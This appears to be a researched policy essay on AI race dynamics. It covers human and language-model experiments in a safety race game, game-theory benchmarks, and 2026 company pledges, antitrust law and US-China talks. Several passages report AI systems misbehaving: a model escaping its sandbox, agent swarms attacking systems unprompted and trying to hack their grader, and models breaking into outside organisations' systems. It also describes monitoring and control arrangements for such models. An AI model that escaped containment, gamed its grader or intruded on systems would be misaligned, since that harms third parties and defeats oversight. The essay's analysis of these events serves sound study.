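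The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that the player would be unsafe more than doubled, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was much weaker in a second analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, so part of it may come from pairs who were unsafe throughout.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the study's title that falling behind makes people less safe. After a round in which both players had been safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to be unsafe again. Unsafe moves also put people ahead, so it is hard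 to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

### How far the race resembles a real one

The players risked a few pounds, and their choices put no one else in danger. They also knew exactly how likely a setback was, whereas AI developers' estimates of the danger differ by large factors. The players couldn't talk to each other, so they couldn't make the kind of promises that raise cooperation in many other experiments.

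Each company was also played by one person. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a foreign-policy experiment in which groups judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and changed their minds less after new information. If boards and cabinets behave the same way, they may be quicker than these players to assume that a rival will race, and slower to notice when it stops.

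The most important difference is that the loser of this race cannot suffer a setback. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses the unsafe option, a rival who starts with the safe option and then copies that player finishes half a step behind. The rival keeps 16.6 points for certain, while the winner's expected score is only 11.8. Coming second is better than winning in this case, which would not be true if a disaster hit both companies. The experiment is therefore a better model of dangers that affect one company, such as a product failure that ruins its reputation, than of a catastrophe that everyone shares.

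### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven models play against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Five of the seven are smaller, cheaper models, so the group is a poor sample of the best AI available in 2026.

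The table shows how unsafe play by people and by five models changed with the maximum risk. These are the models with published figures at each risk level. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |
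| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, and the two OpenAI models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 responded the most, almost always making unsafe moves when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. That policy happens to suit a pair of identical players, because two unsafe players score slightly more than two safe ones when the risk is 10 per cent and far less when it is 90 per cent.

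People differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was more varied and matched the average human rate, but its mix of patterns still differed from the human one. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in another way, since its rival's last move best predicted its next one.

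Further races among three, four and five companies used only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model showed the steady rise in unsafe play that theory would suggest. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the races don't isolate the effect of competition. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last, while position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano.

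### How wording changes the models' play

The description of the company's chief executive usually affected the models' play more than the actual risk did. Pham and colleagues described the executive at six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. A study that asks a model to play a bold executive will therefore mostly measure how the model interprets the word "bold".

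A model may also play without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 per cent of the time. Its rate of unsafe play varied between 0 and about 33 per cent when the story was set in different industries or settings, although the rules stayed the same. Larger models probably keep track of the race better, but the team didn't test the seven models this way, so it is unclear how much of their play reflects a considered strategy.

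### Asking models for a single decision

Cobben and colleagues started from a public catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out the risks that involve several parties with conflicting or shared interests, match them to six classic games and write a scenario for each match. In one scenario, the head of machine learning at a company called NovaMind has to decide whether to finish the alignment work before releasing a system that will run power grids. A competitor, Chronos, faces the same decision. NovaMind would win the market if it released early while Chronos waited, and its worst outcome would be to wait while Chronos released early, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

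The model reads the story from each side separately and recommends an action for each. Cobben and colleagues then check whether the two actions give the highest combined payoff. Across 15 models, the recommended actions did so in 61 per cent of scenarios. The table shows the results for three of the games.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 15 models** | 47% | 77% | 57% |
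| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 49% | 66% | 64% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 54% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved most like a textbook player, defecting when that was the dominant move and cooperating when cooperation was an equilibrium. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead reached the best joint outcome more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. They may have rejected defection in the prisoner's dilemma as betrayal, but chosen the cautious option in the stag hunt because it looked responsible. Cobben and colleagues found some evidence in four models' written reasoning that moral considerations mattered. Concern for everyone's welfare was more common before jointly good outcomes, and maximising one's own payoff was more common before bad ones.

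The models' recommendations depended partly on how the game was presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of jointly best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. When the researchers gave only the numbers, without the story, the models reached mutual defection in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. In games where the players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by about 10 points.

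Cobben and colleagues also added a sentence or two about an institution, such as a contract, a payment or a mediator. A mediator helped most, raising the share of jointly best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But the added text said that a respected mediator had recommended a particular action, and the researchers chose the action that was best for both sides. The result shows that models follow good advice from an authority, but it does not show that mediation would work between rivals who distrust the mediator.

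Promises sometimes made things worse. In chicken, both players refused to yield in 6 per cent of scenarios without added text. This rose to 26 per cent when each side read that the other intended to yield, and to 38 per cent when each read that the other had signed a contract to do so. It makes sense to go ahead if a rival is sure to yield, but here both sides received the same assurance. Two governments could make this mistake if each learned of the other's concession but did not know that the other had learned of its own.

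### Using models in place of people

Language models differ from people both in how often they cooperate and in how they respond to changing partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more when they kept the same partner (56 per cent of the time) than when partners changed (28 per cent), as the theory of repeated games predicts. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. This fits the studies cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which found that models cooperate considerably more than people in many such games. A simulation built on these models could make a deal look stable even after the threat of retaliation had gone.

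A model's behaviour in one test is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GPT-5-nano was the safest player in the race but was below average across the scenarios in *GT-HarmBench*. Gemini 3 Flash usually cooperated in that benchmark's stag hunts, but it was unsafe in most rounds of the race at 60 per cent, when the race as a whole was a stag hunt.

Language models can differ from people even when a game is realistically detailed. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game about the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models couldn't reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds, and when they simulated team discussions, the characters hardly responded to one another. Today's models may do this better, but researchers would still need to compare them with people in the specific game being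 studied.

Models are therefore useful for testing an experiment before paying people to take part. These trials can reveal confusing instructions, a loophole in the rules or a strategy the designers missed. They can't yet show how often real decision-makers would use that loophole. Mixing several models wouldn't solve this, because the researcher would have to choose the proportion of each, and that choice would determine the result.

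### Using models as advisers

Cobben and colleagues say their tests put the model in the role of an outside adviser, so the results are directly relevant to leaders who consult a model. A high score doesn't necessarily mean good advice, though. An adviser who always recommends restraint in a prisoner's dilemma helps both sides if the rival holds back, but leaves its client with the worst outcome if the rival races. Cobben and colleagues estimated that if different models advised the two sides, the share of prisoner's dilemmas ending in mutual cooperation would fall by 13 points, and the most cooperative models would lose the most.

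In a real negotiation, an adviser could suggest ways to make restraint less risky, such as inspections, a smaller first step or a penalty for cheating. The scenarios allow only two actions and have no next turn, so they don't test whether models would suggest these. Some models may also neglect useful compromises. The models in *AI Arms and Influence* never made a concession, and Payne suggests they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A model that reasons this way would be a poor adviser to a government deciding whether to offer a rival a face-saving way back into a deal.

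A leader can check for some of these weaknesses by putting the same decision to several models, changing the order of the options, asking with and without numerical payoffs, and asking from the rival's side as well as their own. If the recommendation changes when the facts don't, the leader should give it little weight. Agreement among the answers is only modestly reassuring, because models trained on similar material may share the same mistakes.

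## What developers and governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, leading AI companies had promised several kinds of restraint, and the American and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI. None of the documents they had signed limited how fast anyone could develop it. The promises still show what each player in the game will give up and on what condition. A rival has more reason to rely on a promise if outsiders can check whether it is being kept and breaking it would seriously harm the party that made it.

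### Promises by one company

In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, without waiting for rivals to do the same.

OpenAI may have sacrificed less by pausing than it seemed. By 11 September, it was so short of computing power for users of its GPT-6 Astra model that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI could use the chips it took away from training to serve customers, so an outsider can't tell how much it gave up for safety.

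Anthropic made its first commitment on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since the summer, AI systems have done more of the work of building their successors, and progress has sped up. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

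His plan has three steps: AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of other companies. Under this step, companies give up some secrecy but do not have to slow down.

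By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced steps that do affect its speed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the first two steps in the table, and *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the third.

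| Anthropic's promise | How outsiders could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Evaluators on site could see when the training run starts | Research into better training methods can continue |
| Wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it to improve later models' capabilities | Evaluators would need records of how staff use the model | Someone has to decide which models and which research count |
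| Move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team | Evaluators could count them | The company can still hire others for capabilities research |

Anthropic's six-week delay pushes the start of pretraining from November to January, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) harder to steal. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

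METR has found that the length of software tasks an AI system can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a rival's models would handle tasks about 27 per cent longer after six weeks and 8 per cent longer after 14 days. Anthropic would fall behind by less than this, because neither promise stops the rest of its research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the new promise to slowing down to 85. If self-improving AI needs six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add 84 days. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step and an experiment, so its main use may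 be to show that a company can obey such a rule and let others verify it.

No court or regulator could make Anthropic keep these promises. If it broke them, any penalty would come from people who had believed them. Amodei argues that such people have more influence than outsiders realise. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If this is right, safety practices help a company hire better staff, which offsets part of what it loses by being careful.

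Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to help them get the job. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front to set an example, so it speeds up the race it wants to civilise. A visible practice, such as admitting evaluators, probably attracts recruits more than a long delay does, since a delay could leave them working on weaker models than their friends at other companies.

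OpenAI has followed Anthropic twice. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to adopt them. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's delay with its own next flagship model. Anthropic explained its delay by its own security and alignment work, so the two companies may have had similar problems in the same month, but they could also be starting to match each other's restraint. A better test will come when one of them resumes training and the other has to decide whether to wait.

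### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If every company made and kept such a promise, a race would end early. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A company that thinks this way will never judge a rival careful enough to help.

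OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 contained the opposite kind of condition, which allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This protects a careful company from losing its market to a careless one, but it can also lead more companies to become careless. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. On average, 0.5 of them will do so in a year, and there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will. If the other four respond to such a release by relaxing their safeguards, the average number of careless companies rises to about two.

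The clause could deter the first careless release if every company feared what the others would do next. Grim trigger works the same way and has the same weakness. A company that cares mainly about its own sales may not mind if its rivals become less safe, while the public bears most of the added danger.

In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (an AI system designing its own successor), Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or stop for a while if its closest rivals provably did the same. A pause would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries. They would have to agree on what starts and ends it and who settles disputes, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, another company, possibly a less careful one, would take the lead.

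Anthropic gives up nothing by making the offer until someone builds a way to verify a pause, and even then it has only said what it expects to do. With the offer, Anthropic is claiming to rivals that the game is a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma. Aumann's objection applies, though, because a company that meant to cheat would make the same claim.

Altman raised a similar idea in September, when he told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Both statements differ from the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from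 the weak ones available. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A company gives up less by pausing if it can use the time, so stronger models may have made conditional offers to pause more sincere.

### Joint statements and the objections to them

The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and senior staff at Google. They called on Washington to back joint work with other countries on tools for pacing automated AI research. These tools would make it possible to slow down, but the signatories did not say that anyone should do so yet. The request does not bind their employers, and the comments beneath it express personal views.

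John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt, where two companies may both want to hold back, but each will race if it thinks the other doesn't know they both do. A public list of names removes some of that doubt. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

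*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay on 12 September, within nine hours of its publication. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of them specified a speed, a start date or a way to measure the companies' progress.

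Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Giving up a large share sale looks like a costlier signal than a post on social media. However, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors later that month (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so it may have given up little of the money it needed.

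The timing gave critics reason for suspicion. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of a danger to humanity, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors.

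Sacks's test is fair for a company that says racing is bad for it whatever others do, but too strict for one that wants everyone to slow down and expects to lose by going first. Such a company would fail even if it were sincere, as would the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The November delays partly meet the challenge, because Anthropic and OpenAI announced them although no law required them to.

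A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic before the second essay better supports the suspicion of regulatory capture, since it would have prevented states from passing many AI laws of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill wasn't clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even when they had complied with AI legislation. A company trying to protect itself with friendly rules would be unlikely to ask for these terms, but it matters more whether Anthropic supports them when Congress has a bill to vote on.

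Another objection is that, as Berkowitz notes, nobody in China was having similar doubts. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down more. He therefore wants to keep export controls on chips, which protect that lead. The same limit applies to a leader that pauses alone in Gan's model. A six-month lead might allow a few six-week delays, but it wouldn't allow a year or two of alignment work unless China slowed down as well.

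The companies have begun to propose different terms. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on these limits, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

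Amodei gives more of the work to government. He wants a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a new model or uses one internally. A federal agency or a licensed auditor would test the results and try to steal the model's weights in a simulated attack. The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The two plans overlap enough to make a deal possible, but neither gives a number for the limit.

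### How antitrust law restricts a joint slowdown

American companies that settled on a numerical limit might break the law by signing an agreement to respect it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few types, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. As Felstead explains, a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

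Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety as one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials decided not to.

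The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. The scheme has several versions.

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
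| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | The developers have made no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate | One developer's failed test still stops another's product |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement with one another | High | A court could treat it as a plain agreement to limit output |

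The law therefore discourages the terms that would make a pause hold. A clear commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help make the companies comply, but would also help prove in court that an agreement existed.

Companies can also hold back without signing anything, by slowing down publicly and speeding up again if the others don't follow. The November delays would fit this pattern, and they carry little legal risk as long as each company decides for itself. This is the legally safest way to cooperate, but it is fragile because, without a shared definition of a breach, a company can't easily tell whether a rival has cheated or found a better method.

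Company heads disagree about how much the law matters. Altman said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. They may be talking about different measures, since any company can improve its own safeguards, but a common limit on the speed of development requires an agreement.

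Felstead proposes two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could publish guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. Guidance would still leave companies exposed to private lawsuits and state enforcement. It would be better for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's proposed legislation would do this and would also bind American companies that refused to join a voluntary deal.

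Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies. A few large developers could call a pause a safety measure and use it to protect their profits from new competitors. An outside body that decides when a pause starts and ends would make this harder.

### What the companies signed at the White House

The American government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a framework for officials to spend up to a month examining the most advanced models for national security risks before release. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's advantage in AI, according to the broadcaster WBOC.

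On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
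- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the internal team might have prevented this, if its members had been willing to overrule the executives.

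The accord creates no new legal requirements, so a regulator couldn't punish a company for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

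Its four layers all concern how carefully a company works. A developer could satisfy every one of them while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. This helps explain why six fiercely competitive companies could agree within weeks of Amodei's first essay. They gave up little by signing, and a company that refused would have offended the president and worried the public. Barrett's results on treaties also suggest caution about agreements that everyone joins.

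The accord could still make a stronger deal easier to reach. Outside auditors would let each company show its rivals that it was keeping a promise, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings let them talk between turns, which usually raises cooperation in experiments. But they couldn't safely use the meetings to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI, because a voluntary accord gives them no legal duty to cite in their defence. All six signatories are also American, so the accord doesn't cover Chinese developers.

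### What governments have told one another

The United States and China held summits in September and November 2026. Their results vary in how far either government put them in writing.

| Result | Source of the claim | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (September) | The US government | Publicly announced |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November) | Trump | No details |
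| AI should stay under human control (November) | China's account of the talks | A general principle |
| People must always take part in military decisions made with AI (November) | Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary | In no written statement released after the talks |

Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei applauded the incident channel in his second essay. Catherine Thorbecke compared the two governments' accounts of the November talks in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent's claim comes from Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

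The incident channel is the most practical of these results. If a Chinese training run failed and officials suspected American sabotage, they could use the channel to ask before retaliating. Both governments benefit from avoiding an unintended conflict, so each has a reason to keep the channel open without an outside enforcer. The channel can't establish whether sabotage occurred, though, because a guilty government would also deny it.

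Keeping people involved in military decisions would be harder to check. An inspector can't tell from a weapon whether an officer considered a decision for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds. Without an agreed text, the governments could also disagree in good faith about what they had promised and whether either had broken it.

According to ABC News, Amodei has ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping to make biological weapons. A shared requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The ranking fits the theory, because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so neither would gain much by breaking the ban, but each would gain by secretly exceeding the speed limit.

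Amodei argues that slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares it to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose one country breaks the deal by developing at full speed, and the other discovers this after six months. If both had promised to stop completely, the cheating country would gain six months of progress. If they had promised to develop at half speed, it would gain three months, and at four-fifths speed only about five weeks. A mild limit is therefore easier to sustain, although it leaves less extra time for safety work.

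On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China. Many of its other members have no frontier developers, so they would give up almost nothing by signing.

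The compact is still a proposal. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order avoids putting British companies under rules that don't apply to their competitors. But it also means Britain will ask other governments to accept independent checks before it has passed its own dedicated AI law. The compact's part on incidents may be the easiest to agree on, since the United States and China have already announced a channel for reporting them to each other.
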